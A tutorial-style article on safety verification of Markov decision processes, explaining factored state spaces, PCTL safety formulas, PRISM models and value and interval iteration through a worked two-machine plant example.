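# Safety verification of Markov decision processes with factored state spaces

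## Markov decision processes, features and safety properties

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. At each step the process is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the next state follows at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Verifying the safety of an MDP means computing the probability that it violates a stated requirement, for instance that a robot must not collide with anything before it reaches its goal, and comparing the result with a limit. The standard technique is probabilistic model checking. Researchers developed its first algorithms in the 1980s to prove randomised computer programs correct (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). Engineers have since used the technique on airbags, pacemakers and satellites.

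The main obstacle is the number of states, which grows quickly because a model needs one for every combination of circumstances that matters. But when each state is a list of values, a modeller can often describe the dynamics one value at a time, and software can sometimes work from that description without listing the states.

### States, actions and features

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and a transition function $P$. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, $P(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over next states, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. Labels such as "unsafe" mark the states that matter to a requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, gives essentially this definition. Work on planning and reinforcement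 learning usually adds a reward for each state or action, but verifying a probability does not require one.

The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. For example, if old machines break more often than new ones, a model whose states leave out age is not Markovian. Adding age to the state restores the property but increases the number of states.

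A *feature* is one variable of the state description, and a state assigns a value to every feature. In the running example of Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot fetches coffee and mail. Its location and the tidiness of the lab each have five possible values, and four other features are binary, such as whether the robot is holding coffee, so there are 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. A *flat model* lists every state and every transition separately. A *factored model* of the same MDP represents each state as a list of feature values and specifies the transitions feature by feature, commonly with a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph that shows which current features each feature's next value depends on.

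### Two machines

A smaller example is a plant with two machines, each up or down, so there are two features and four states. At each step an operator may idle, service machine 1 or service machine 2. A serviced machine is up at the next step with probability 0.95, whether it was up or down before. An unserviced machine that is up fails with probability 0.1, except that machine 2 fails with probability 0.3 if machine 1 is currently down. An unserviced machine that is down stays down. Given the current state and the action, the two machines change independently. The state with both machines down is unsafe and *absorbing*, meaning that the process never leaves it, even if the operator services a machine.

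The example is a small variant of one in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011), where a system administrator looks after a network of computers. Each computer fails more often when a neighbour is down, and the administrator can reboot one per step. The administrator earns money for every working machine, so the aim is a high income over time. In the two-machine example here, the only concern is the chance of losing both machines.

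Written out flat, the example looks like this, leaving out the absorbing state:

| Now | Action | Both up | Only 1 up | Only 2 up | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | idle | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Both up | service 1 | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Both up | service 2 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Only 1 up | idle | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only 1 up | service 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
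| Only 1 up | service 2 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Only 2 up | idle | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only 2 up | service 1 | 0.665 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Only 2 up | service 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each entry is a product of one number per machine. In the first row, for instance, both machines fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

### Policies and induced chains

How dangerous the plant is depends on what the operator does, so the table alone does not determine it. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, explains that one can assign probabilities to whole runs of an MDP only after resolving every choice in it. A *policy* resolves these choices with a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the history so far. A policy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state, and *deterministic*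 if it never randomises. The two-machine plant has 27 memoryless deterministic policies, since there are three actions in each of the three states where the choice makes a difference.

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the *induced chain*, which has probabilities but no choices. If the policy is memoryless, the chain has the same states as the MDP. If the policy depends on the history, each finite history becomes a separate state, so the chain may be infinite.

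The policy "always service machine 1" induces a chain consisting of the three "service 1" rows of the table plus the absorbing state. Starting with both machines up, the chain is in the unsafe state after one step with probability 0.005. Otherwise, it can reach that state on the second step through "both up" (0.855 × 0.005), "only 1 up" (0.095 × 0.05) or "only 2 up" (0.045 × 0.015). The probability of losing both machines within two steps is therefore 0.0147.

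### A safety requirement as a formula

In model checking a safety requirement takes the form of a formula, and most of the formulas here belong to *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). A typical one sets a bound on the probability of some pattern in the run of the process. The requirement that the plant lose both machines within two steps with probability at most 0.05 reads

$$P_{\le 0.05}\,(F^{\le 2}\ \textit{both down}).$$

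F stands for "eventually", and the superscript limits it to two steps. *The P operator*, a page in the manual for PRISM, another widely used model checker, lists the other common patterns. X means "in the next state", G means "always", and $a\ U\ b$ ("until") means that $b$ holds in some state and $a$ holds in every state before that one. G and U also have versions with a step limit.

In the plant, every action in every state leads directly to "both down" with probability at least 0.005. Without a step limit, the probability of eventual failure is therefore 1 under every policy, so the unbounded requirement would not separate good policies from bad ones.

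Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a different form of requirement, $P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg \textit{collision}\ U\ \textit{goal})$, under which a robot must reach its goal without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99. A reward function could also penalise collisions, but Gross notes that it would only trade them off against progress and could not enforce a probability bound. The formula requires more than safety, because a robot that stands still for ever violates it. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, use a narrower class of formulas, those whose violation can be observed in finite time. This class excludes "until" but includes "weak until", which forbids collisions before the goal without requiring the robot to reach it.

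Given the model and the formula, a model checker computes the probability over every possible run of the model, weighted by how likely each run is. This is what "property-based" means here. Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, a limited number of times and records what happens. In the plant under "always service machine 1", a tester who simulates a hundred two-step runs has about a 23% chance of never seeing both machines down, since 0.9853 to the hundredth power is about 0.23. Storm computes the probability of both machines being down within two steps as 0.0147, up to a small numerical error. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *statistical model checking*, a more disciplined form of sampling that simulates many runs and attaches a statistical guarantee to the estimate. They say it works particularly well on models without choices and over a limited number of steps. When choices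 are left open, the tester first has to decide which policy to sample from.

### Every policy, some policy, or one

"The plant is safe" can therefore mean three different things, and they call for different computations. For the requirement above, with both machines up at the start:

- *Every policy keeps the risk within the limit.* The number to check is the maximum probability over all policies. It is 0.0541, and the operator who always idles attains it. The limit is 0.05, so the claim is false.
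- *Some policy keeps the risk within the limit.* Now the minimum decides. It is about 0.0104, which an operator gets by servicing whichever machine is down, and machine 1 when both are up. The claim is true.
- *This particular policy keeps the risk within the limit.* There is nothing to maximise or minimise, only the induced chain. "Always service machine 1" passes with 0.0147. If the limit were 0.012 it would fail, although a safe policy would still exist.

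When the requirement is a lower bound on the probability of a good outcome, the minimum probability over all policies is checked instead of the maximum. For example, if every policy must bring the robot safely to its goal with probability at least 0.99, then the minimum probability of doing so must be at least 0.99, as described in the PRISM tutorial slides.

A PCTL formula with a bound, checked directly on an MDP, is a claim about every policy. This is the right reading when nobody can guarantee how the choices will be made. Forejt and colleagues mention that modellers also use open choices to represent an environment of unknown behaviour, the order in which parallel components act, and parts of a system too complicated to model in detail. A designer controls none of these, so a guarantee has to hold in the worst case. If the choices belong to a controller that has not been built yet, it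 is more useful to claim that some policy satisfies the property, and PRISM can produce a policy that attains the optimum along with the optimal value. If the controller already exists, the claim can be about its policy alone. The controller may be a neural network, as in Gross's experiments, or a large language model that chooses each action, as in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025). In both cases Storm checks the Markov chain that the policy induces.

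The memory a policy needs depends on the formula. For "eventually" and "until" without a step limit, some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the maximum probability, and another attains the minimum. With a step limit, a memoryless policy may not be enough, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen illustrate this in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* with a choice between an action that reaches the target almost surely but slowly and one that reaches it immediately or not at all. To maximise the probability of arriving in time, an agent must count steps, taking the slow action while enough remain and the risky one otherwise.

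Formulas with one probability bound inside another are also ambiguous. An example is the requirement that, with probability at least 0.9, the plant stays for ten steps in states where the risk of losing both machines at the next step is at most 0.2. Ohlmann and colleagues observe that model checkers often allow a different policy for each bound. On that reading, the state "only 2 up" fails the inner condition because idling there carries a risk of 0.3. If the whole formula must use a single policy, and that policy services the broken machine, the risk in the same state is 0.015 and the condition holds. Building a controller requires the single-policy reading, which makes finding a suitable policy much harder. For policies that may use the history, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists, even for the safety formulas alone.

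### From two machines to twenty

The example extends to $n$ machines in a line. Each machine after the first depends on its left-hand neighbour as machine 2 depends on machine 1, the operator can idle or service any one machine, and the unsafe state is the one with all machines down. This description is hardly longer than before, but the flat model now needs $2^n$ states and a $2^n \times 2^n$ transition matrix for each action. With twenty machines, there are 1,048,576 states and 21 actions, and each action's matrix has $2^{40}$ entries, about 1.1 trillion. At eight bytes per entry, each matrix would take up nearly nine terabytes.

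This growth is called the *state explosion*. Storing only the non-zero entries helps, but not enough. When the operator idles, a machine that is up may stay up or fail, and a machine that is down stays down. Each machine therefore has three possible transitions out of four, so 20 machines give $3^{20}$ non-zero entries, or roughly 3.5 billion. Each further machine triples that number.

The number of policies grows far faster, to 21 raised to the power of about a million, but model checking does not require trying them one by one. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) gave algorithms for PCTL on models with both chance and choice that run in time polynomial in the size of the system. The obstacle is that this size is exponential in the number of features. In experiments that Baier, Hermanns and Katoen report, the largest MDP that Storm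 could build and solve within 10,000 seconds, with every state stored explicitly, had about 130 million states. A system with 27 up-or-down features already has more states than that.

Two lines of research addressed this problem. In AI planning, where the goal was a policy with a high expected reward, researchers had long described actions by the few features they change. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks argued for treating MDPs in the same way, so that software could exploit the structure instead of relying on an analyst to hand-craft a small state space. For their office robot moving steadily in one direction, the flat matrix has 160,000 entries and the factored description has 66. This is close to a best case, since the six features then evolve without affecting one another. The other line began with the verification of non-probabilistic circuits and programs. Earlier methods had kept the states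 in a list or table that grew in proportion to their number. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond*, replaced it with decision diagrams, which are graphs that store a large set or function compactly by sharing its equal parts. Baier, Clarke and colleagues (1997), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Processes*, applied the method to PCTL on Markov chains, and later work extended it to MDPs.

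## Writing the transition function one feature at a time

Both lines of research start from a description of how each feature changes. For every action $a$ and every feature $X_i$, the modeller names the current features that affect the next value of $X_i$. These are the *parents* of $X_i$ under $a$. A *feature table* then gives the probability of each next value, with one row for each combination of the parents' values. Multiplying one entry per feature yields the probability of a whole next state:

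$$P(s,a,s') = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\big(s'_i \mid s[\mathrm{Pa}_a(i)],\, a\big).$$

Here $s'_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the next state, and $s[\mathrm{Pa}_a(i)]$ stands for the current values of that feature's parents. The formula assumes that the features' next values are independent given the current state and the action. A power cut that stops both machines at once would violate this assumption.

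A dynamic Bayesian network shows the parents as arcs between two copies of every feature, one for the current step and one for the next. Guestrin and colleagues draw a separate network for each action. In the plant, the network for idling has an arc from machine 1 to its own next value and arcs from both machines to the next value of machine 2. The absence of an arc from machine 2 to the next value of machine 1 means that the state of machine 2 is irrelevant to predicting machine 1 one step ahead.

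### The tables for the plant

Each number below is the probability that the machine is up at the next step.

| Machine | Now | idle | service 1 | service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | machine 1 up | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 1 | machine 1 down | 0 | 0.95, but 0 if machine 2 is down too | 0 |
| 2 | both up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | only 2 up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 2 | only 1 up | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

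Multiplying these entries recovers the flat table. For example, if only machine 2 is up, servicing machine 1 leaves both up with probability 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665.

With 20 machines in a line, machine 1 still has two rows under the idle action, and each of the other 19 has four. That makes 2 + 19 × 4 = 78 rows, compared with $2^{40}$ entries in the flat matrix. In general, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks note, $n$ binary features with at most $k$ parents each need no more than $n2^k$ rows per action. Even if every machine depended on all 20, the independence assumption alone would reduce the 1.1 trillion matrix entries to about 21 million rows.

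Writing a separate network for each action repeats many tables. Servicing machine 7 changes only machine 7's table, yet a modeller with 21 separate networks writes out the other 19 tables again. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe how to avoid this by adding the choice of action to the network as one more parent.

The cell with the exception is more awkward, because the rule that the plant never recovers from total failure gives machine 1 an extra parent whenever the operator services it. With 20 machines, the serviced machine depends on all 20, and its table has $2^{20}$ rows. A modeller who only wants the probability of reaching the failed state can drop the rule, because what happens afterwards doesn't affect that probability. For other properties the rule has to stay, and a plain table is a poor way to write it.

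### Shorter forms of a table

All but one of those million rows contain the same number, 0.95. A decision tree with 21 leaves avoids this repetition. It tests the machines in order and returns 0.95 at the first one that is up. If all of them are down, it returns 0.

The regularity behind this is *context-specific independence*. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) defines variables $X$ and $Y$ as independent in a context $c$, given $Z$, if $P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c)$, where $c$ fixes the values of some other variables. In the paper's first example, a variable has three binary parents, and one value of the first parent makes the other two irrelevant, so five distributions suffice instead of eight. Similarly, under the idle action, a machine that is down stays down whatever its neighbour does, so each four-row table becomes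 a tree with three leaves, and the total for 20 machines falls from 78 to 59.

The savings can be larger when features have many values. When the office robot tries to deliver coffee, the table for "coffee request outstanding" has 20 rows, one for each combination of the request, the coffee and five locations. These rows cover only three cases. If the robot is in the office with coffee, it leaves the request outstanding with probability 0.05. Otherwise, an existing request persists, and if there is none, a new one arrives with probability 0.2. A tree that tests the coffee, then the office, then the request has five leaves, because the request test appears on two branches. A decision graph has only three leaves, because those branches share a single request test. Model checkers store whole models in a related form.

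Some simple rules need very large trees. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when an odd number of $k$ sensors have tripped. There are only two cases, odd and even, but a tree has to test every sensor on every branch, so it has $2^k$ leaves. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest tree can be exponentially larger than a description that uses arbitrary logical conditions. They prefer trees because experts can easily read and fill them in, and because a program can quickly find which parents matter in a given context.

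Trees also don't help when every parent always matters but each acts separately. In the computer network of Guestrin and colleagues, a working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if it doesn't. With several neighbours, each failed one can bring the machine down independently of the rest. This pattern, called a *noisy-or*, needs one number per neighbour, whereas a table doubles in length with each added neighbour.

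Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, use a more general notation that they take from earlier work by Strehl. A function $D$ assigns a *dependency identifier* to each combination of state, action and feature, and there is one distribution per identifier:

$$P(s,a,s') = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(s'_i \mid D(s,a,X_i)\big).$$

Different states and different features can share an identifier. The line of 20 machines needs only four identifiers: "just serviced" (up at the next step with probability 0.95), "running" (0.9), "running beside a broken neighbour" (0.7) and "broken" (0). The rule about total failure needs no fifth identifier, since $D$ can assign "broken" to a serviced machine when all the machines are down. The remaining complexity is in $D$, which someone still has to write as a tree or a set of rules. But there are only four distributions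 to estimate, which matters when the probabilities come from data.

### Features that change together

The product formula fails when the next values of two features are correlated even after the current state and action are known. Adding an arc from one feature's next value to the other's fixes this.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates this with a sand castle. There are two features, *moat* and *castle*, and two actions, digging and building. If there is no moat, digging creates one with probability 1/2. Digging changes nothing else. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. A castle that is already standing stays standing.

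An existing moat survives with probability 3/4 if the castle was already there, with probability 1 if the builder has just built the castle, and with probability 1/2 if the attempt to build it failed. The table for *moat* therefore has to refer to both the old value of *castle* and its new value, which Littman and colleagues write as "castle:new".

From a state with a moat and no castle, one attempt to build leads to both with probability 0.5, the moat alone with probability 0.25, and neither with probability 0.25. The moat therefore survives with probability 0.75, and the castle stands with probability 0.5. A modeller who treated these two events as independent would calculate the probability of ending with neither as 0.125, which is half the true value and would understate the risk if that were the unsafe event. The model would also assign a probability of 0.125 to a castle without a moat,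 which is impossible after one attempt from this state.

To prevent circular definitions, Littman and colleagues put the features in order and let each tree refer only to new values that earlier trees have already settled. The formula becomes

$$P(s,a,s') = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\big(s'_i \mid s,\, s'_1,\dots,s'_{i-1},\, a\big),$$

which is the chain rule of probability and holds for any joint distribution. A simulator can still draw the next state quickly, one feature at a time in the given order. What may disappear is the saving in size. The last feature can have up to $2n-1$ parents, and in the worst case the tables are as large as the flat matrix, so within-step arcs pay off only when there are few of them or the tables are regular.

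### Translating between notations

Planning researchers often describe an action by its outcomes instead. A *probabilistic STRIPS operator* distinguishes a few situations and lists the possible sets of changes in each, with their probabilities. Features that an outcome doesn't mention keep their values. Correlated changes are easy to write this way, but independent ones can make the list very long. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks give the example of spraying ten parts, where each part independently gets painted with probability 0.9. A dynamic Bayesian network needs ten numbers for this, while a list of outcomes may need $2^{10}$ entries.

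Even so, Littman and colleagues state that the two notations are computationally equivalent, meaning that a program can convert a model from either into the other in polynomial time, with at most polynomial growth in the description. The result comes from *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997). It is consistent with the spray-painting example because the conversion may introduce new features and actions, which Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe as having no physical meaning in the original problem. Anyone verifying a converted model has to keep track of these additions. For example, if the conversion splits one step into several, a limit of $k$ steps in the safety requirement must be increased to match.

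Software can translate between planning and model-checking languages in both directions. Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018) translate JANI, an input language for several model checkers, into PPDDL, a planning language, in *Compiling Probabilistic Model Checking into Probabilistic Planning*. The *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* documents a script that turns PPDDL into JANI.

### The plant in the PRISM language

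Here is the two-machine plant as an input file for PRISM:

```
mdp

module machine1
  m1 : bool init true;
  [idle]      m1         -> 0.9:(m1'=true) + 0.1:(m1'=false);
  [idle]     !m1         -> true;
  [service1]  m1 | m2    -> 0.95:(m1'=true) + 0.05:(m1'=false);
  [service1] !m1 & !m2   -> true;
  [service2]  m1         -> 0.9:(m1'=true) + 0.1:(m1'=false);
  [service2] !m1         -> true;
endmodule

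module machine2
  m2 : bool init true;
  [idle]      m2 &  m1   -> 0.9:(m2'=true) + 0.1:(m2'=false);
  [idle]      m2 & !m1   -> 0.7:(m2'=true) + 0.3:(m2'=false);
  [idle]     !m2         -> true;
  [service1]  m2 &  m1   -> 0.9:(m2'=true) + 0.1:(m2'=false);
  [service1]  m2 & !m1   -> 0.7:(m2'=true) + 0.3:(m2'=false);
  [service1] !m2         -> true;
  [service2]  m1 | m2    -> 0.95:(m2'=true) + 0.05:(m2'=false);
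  [service2] !m1 & !m2   -> true;
endmodule

label "both_down" = !m1 & !m2;
```

A PRISM model consists of *modules*, usually one for each component of the system. Each module declares *typed variables*, which are the features. They can be Boolean, as here, or integers in a fixed range, such as `x : [0..3]`. The remaining lines are *guarded commands*. The condition before the arrow is the guard, and the command is available only in states that satisfy it. The possible updates and their probabilities follow the arrow, where `m1'` is the new value of `m1` and `true` on its own means that nothing changes. A guard may read the variables of any module, but a command may write only the variables of its own module. Each command in the example corresponds to a leaf of a tree-shaped table.

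The words in square brackets are action labels. Two modules that share a label must carry out their commands for it simultaneously, and PRISM implements the product formula by multiplying their probabilities. In an example from PRISM's *Composition and synchronisation*, one module moves with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.8, so both move with probability 0.72.

The last line defines a *label* over the features, which properties can then use. For example, `Pmax=? [ F<=2 "both_down" ]` denotes the maximum probability that both machines are down at the same time within two steps. With 20 machines, a similar line of 20 conditions picks out one of about a million states.

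Within-step arcs are harder to express, because the right-hand side of an update always refers to old values, as PRISM's *Commands* stresses. If `x` and `y` are both 0, the update `(x'=1)&(y'=x)` leaves `y` at 0. A module for the moat therefore couldn't react to the new value of the castle in the same step. The natural solution is to put both features in one module and list the joint outcomes:

```
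[erect] moat & !castle -> 0.5:(castle'=true) + 0.25:true
                          + 0.25:(moat'=false);
```

This is the planners' style of description, and PRISM combines it with the product formula: joint outcomes inside a module, products across modules.

However, a PRISM file isn't necessarily factored. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checks a model of intensive-care treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. The treatment policy receives 47 clinical features for each state, but the PRISM model has a single integer variable that numbers the states, and its commands list the transitions from each number separately. By the definition used here, it is a flat model with clinical labels added.

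### Moving together or taking turns

In the plant, both machines change at every step. This *synchronous* model suits systems that run on a common clock. If two modules have no label in common, PRISM *interleaves* them, so one module moves while the other stands still. In an MDP, the choice of which module moves is nondeterministic, like the choice of action. Interleaving suits concurrent programs or networked devices whose relative speeds are unknown. Each step is then one move by one component, so "within ten steps" allows fewer component moves than it does in a synchronous model.

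Suppose the modeller leaves the brackets of the `idle` commands empty but keeps the service labels. When the operator isn't servicing anything, only one machine now moves per step. The maximum probability of losing both machines within two steps drops from 0.0541 to 0.0423, so with a limit of 0.05, a verifier would wrongly conclude that every policy is safe. The minimum drops from 0.0104 to 0, because a policy can let machine 1 move at every step so that machine 2 never moves, which no real operator can do.

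### Small slips that change the meaning

PRISM also accepts the plant with any of the following mistakes. The risks again refer to losing both machines within two steps.

| Slip | What the file now describes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| `[idle] !m2 -> true` is missing | The operator cannot idle while machine 2 is down | Maximum 0.0496 instead of 0.0541 |
| `machine2` has no `[service1]` commands | Machine 2 stands still while the operator services machine 1 | 0 instead of 0.0147 for "always service machine 1" |
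| `dtmc` in place of `mdp` | A Markov chain that picks each action with probability 1/3 | 0.0256, with no maximum or minimum |

The first two slips look alike but have opposite effects. A module that uses a label somewhere but has no available command for it in the current state blocks the action for all modules, whereas if a module never uses the label, the action goes ahead without that module. The missing `idle` line alone brings the maximum below the limit of 0.05, and it produces no warning because the operator can still choose another action in every state.

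The last slip concerns overlapping guards. In an MDP they represent a choice, but in a Markov chain PRISM chooses uniformly at random among the available commands. PRISM displays a warning when this happens within a module, because the overlap is often a mistake. It treats a file with no model type as an MDP. In a PRISM discussion group thread, *Probability queries for non-determistic transition systems*, Egolf (2024) asked whether PRISM was assuming uniform probabilities for a model with overlapping guards and no explicit probabilities. Dave Parker replied that it does for commands within one module of a Markov chain.

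A reachable state is a *deadlock* if blocking leaves it with no available command. By default, PRISM adds a transition from the state to itself and prints a warning, according to PRISM's *Loading And Building A Model*. For a safety property, this default can make the computed risk too low, because a process stuck in a safe state stays safe forever. The switch `-nofixdl` makes PRISM treat deadlocks as errors, and the query `E[F "deadlock"]` can display a path to a deadlock.

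A parser catches none of the mistakes in the table, which is a particular problem when a language model writes the file. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when language models translate plain English into formal languages, including the planning language PDDL, the results are mostly valid in syntax but often wrong in meaning. A modeller can catch some of these errors by building a small instance, like the plant with two machines, and comparing its transitions with a table worked out by hand.

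## From a safety property to a probability

A model checker receives a model and a formula, and works out in which states the formula is true. PCTL has two kinds of formula. A *state formula* $\Phi$ is true or false in a state, and a *path formula* $\psi$ is true or false of a run, which is an infinite sequence of states:

$$\Phi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid P_{\bowtie p}(\psi) \qquad\quad \psi ::= X\,\Phi \mid \Phi\ U^{\le k}\,\Phi \mid \Phi\ U\ \Phi$$

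Here $a$ is a label, $p$ is a probability, $k$ is a number of steps and $\bowtie$ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines the path operators essentially as follows. On a run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the formula $X\,\Phi$ holds if $\Phi$ is true in $s_1$, and $\Phi_1\ U^{\le k}\ \Phi_2$ holds if $\Phi_2$ is true in some $s_i$ with $i \le k$ and $\Phi_1$ is true in every state before $s_i$. Plain "until" drops the limit on $i$. A state satisfies $P_{\bowtie p}(\psi)$ if the probability of $\psi$ from that state meets the bound under every policy. The other operators are abbreviations. $F^{\le k}\,\Phi$ stands for $\text{true}\ U^{\le k}\ \Phi$, and "always $\Phi$ with probability at least 0.9" means "eventually not $\Phi$ with probability at most 0.1".

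Labels are conditions on features, as in the PRISM file for the plant, and can include numerical comparisons. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. Their label for "all cherries picked" means that the variables `cherries` and `raven` are 0 and above 0, respectively.

### Inner formulas first

The checker begins with the smallest subformulas and works outwards, replacing each by the set of states in which it is true. The nested requirement discussed earlier, which limits the plant's one-step risk for ten steps, reads

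$$P_{\ge 0.9}\big(G^{\le 10}\ P_{\le 0.2}(X\ \textit{both down})\big).$$

The inner formula concerns the highest one-step risk, which is 0.01 with both machines up, 0.1 with only machine 1 up, 0.3 with only machine 2 up, and 1 after total failure. The formula is therefore true exactly when machine 1 is up, so the checker can replace it with a new label for those states. The checker must then decide whether machine 1 stays up for ten steps with probability at least 0.9. If the operator never services machine 1, this probability is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the full formula is false. Constant servicing would raise it to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, which is still too low.

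### Two steps by hand

For a bounded property, the checker counts backwards from the deadline. Let $p_j(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the target from state $s$ within $j$ steps. With no steps left, $p_0$ is 1 in target states and 0 elsewhere. Each further step applies the *Bellman update*, which averages the previous values over the possible next states and takes the best action:

$$p_j(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; p_{j-1}(s').$$

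Target states keep the value 1. In a bounded until, states that satisfy neither side keep the value 0. Replacing max with min gives the lowest probability.

In the plant, the first update simply copies the "both down" column of the flat table:

| State | idle | service 1 | service 2 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Only 1 up | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
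| Only 2 up | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.3 |

The second update weights these values by the probabilities of the first step. If the operator services machine 1 first and then acts as safely as possible, the risk is

$$0.855 \times 0.005 + 0.095 \times 0.005 + 0.045 \times 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.010425.$$

If the operator idles first and then does the worst thing possible, which is to idle again, the risk is

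$$0.81 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.1 + 0.09 \times 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.0541.$$

The same sums for every first action give:

| First action | Lowest two-step risk | Highest two-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0.01585 | 0.0541 |
| service 1 | 0.010425 | 0.03655 |
| service 2 | 0.010925 | 0.04655 |

The smallest and largest entries are the minimum and maximum given earlier, which fall on either side of the 0.05 limit. With one step left and both machines up, it makes no difference which machine the operator services. With two steps left, it is safer to service machine 1, because losing it leaves the plant in a more dangerous state than losing machine 2.

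A limit of $k$ steps takes exactly $k$ updates, so apart from rounding there is no error to control.

### Without a step limit

Unbounded properties have no deadline to count back from. The checker first finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, using only the graph of possible transitions. It searches backwards from the target to find the states whose maximum probability of reaching it is 0. These are the states the search never reaches, since they have no path to the target under any policy. To find the states whose minimum probability is 0, the checker searches backwards again, but adds a state only if each of its actions can lead into the set found so far. From each remaining state, some policy avoids the target for ever.

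Finding the states with probability 1 takes slightly more work. The minimum probability is 1 in states from which no path reaches a state with minimum 0 before reaching the target. To find the states where the maximum is 1, the checker deletes states that cannot reach the target, then actions that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The states that remain have maximum probability 1.

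For the plant, the search shows without any arithmetic that total failure eventually occurs with probability 1. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026) that such searches are often much faster than numerical solution, although one tool's version slowed down some benchmarks in their experiments.

A question that does need arithmetic is whether machine 2 fails no later than machine 1, or "machine 1 up" $U$ "machine 2 down". The probability is 1 in the two states where machine 2 is down, and 0 when only machine 2 is up. That leaves "both up". Its maximum probability $x$ satisfies the *Bellman equation*

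$$x = \max(0.81x + 0.10,\;\; 0.855x + 0.10,\;\; 0.855x + 0.05),$$

with one term each for idling, servicing machine 1 and servicing machine 2. The solution is $x = 0.10/0.145 \approx 0.690$, which the operator attains by always servicing machine 1. A realistic model has one such equation for each remaining state, often millions of them, and each equation refers to the unknowns of other states.

### When value iteration stops too early

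*Value iteration* applies the Bellman update repeatedly, usually starting from 0 in every state outside the target. In the example, it produces 0.1, 0.1855, 0.2586 and so on, approaching 0.690 from below. It usually stops when an update changes the values by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stops after 16 updates at 0.633, even though the error is still 0.056.

A small change shows only that progress is slow, because the error is the sum of all the changes still to come. Here each change is 0.855 times the one before, so the remaining changes add up to about six times the last one, but in a large model nobody knows this factor in advance. Planning and reinforcement learning often avoid the problem by discounting future rewards, which forces the changes to shrink at a known rate, but the probability of a collision has no discount.

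When value iteration starts from 0, it approaches the risk from below, so stopping early makes the system look safer than it is.

Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs that shows the problem. From the start state, one action moves along one of two chains of $n$ states, but each step has a one-half chance of returning to the start. A second action jumps to the end of a chain, where it wins or loses with equal probability. Jumping looks best at first because value iteration needs many updates to propagate the value of continuing along the chains back to the start. The true minimum and maximum probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3, but at $n = 20$, ordinary value iteration in the model checkers Storm and mcsta returned 0.247 and 0.500. If winning were the unsafe event, both tools would have wrongly reported that its probability stays below a limit of 0.6 under every policy.

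### Bounds from both sides

*Interval iteration* runs a second sequence from above, starting at 1 in every state whose value is not already known to be 0. The true value lies between the two sequences, so the gap between them bounds the error. In the example, the gap falls below 0.01 after 30 updates, and the answer lies between 0.683 and 0.692.

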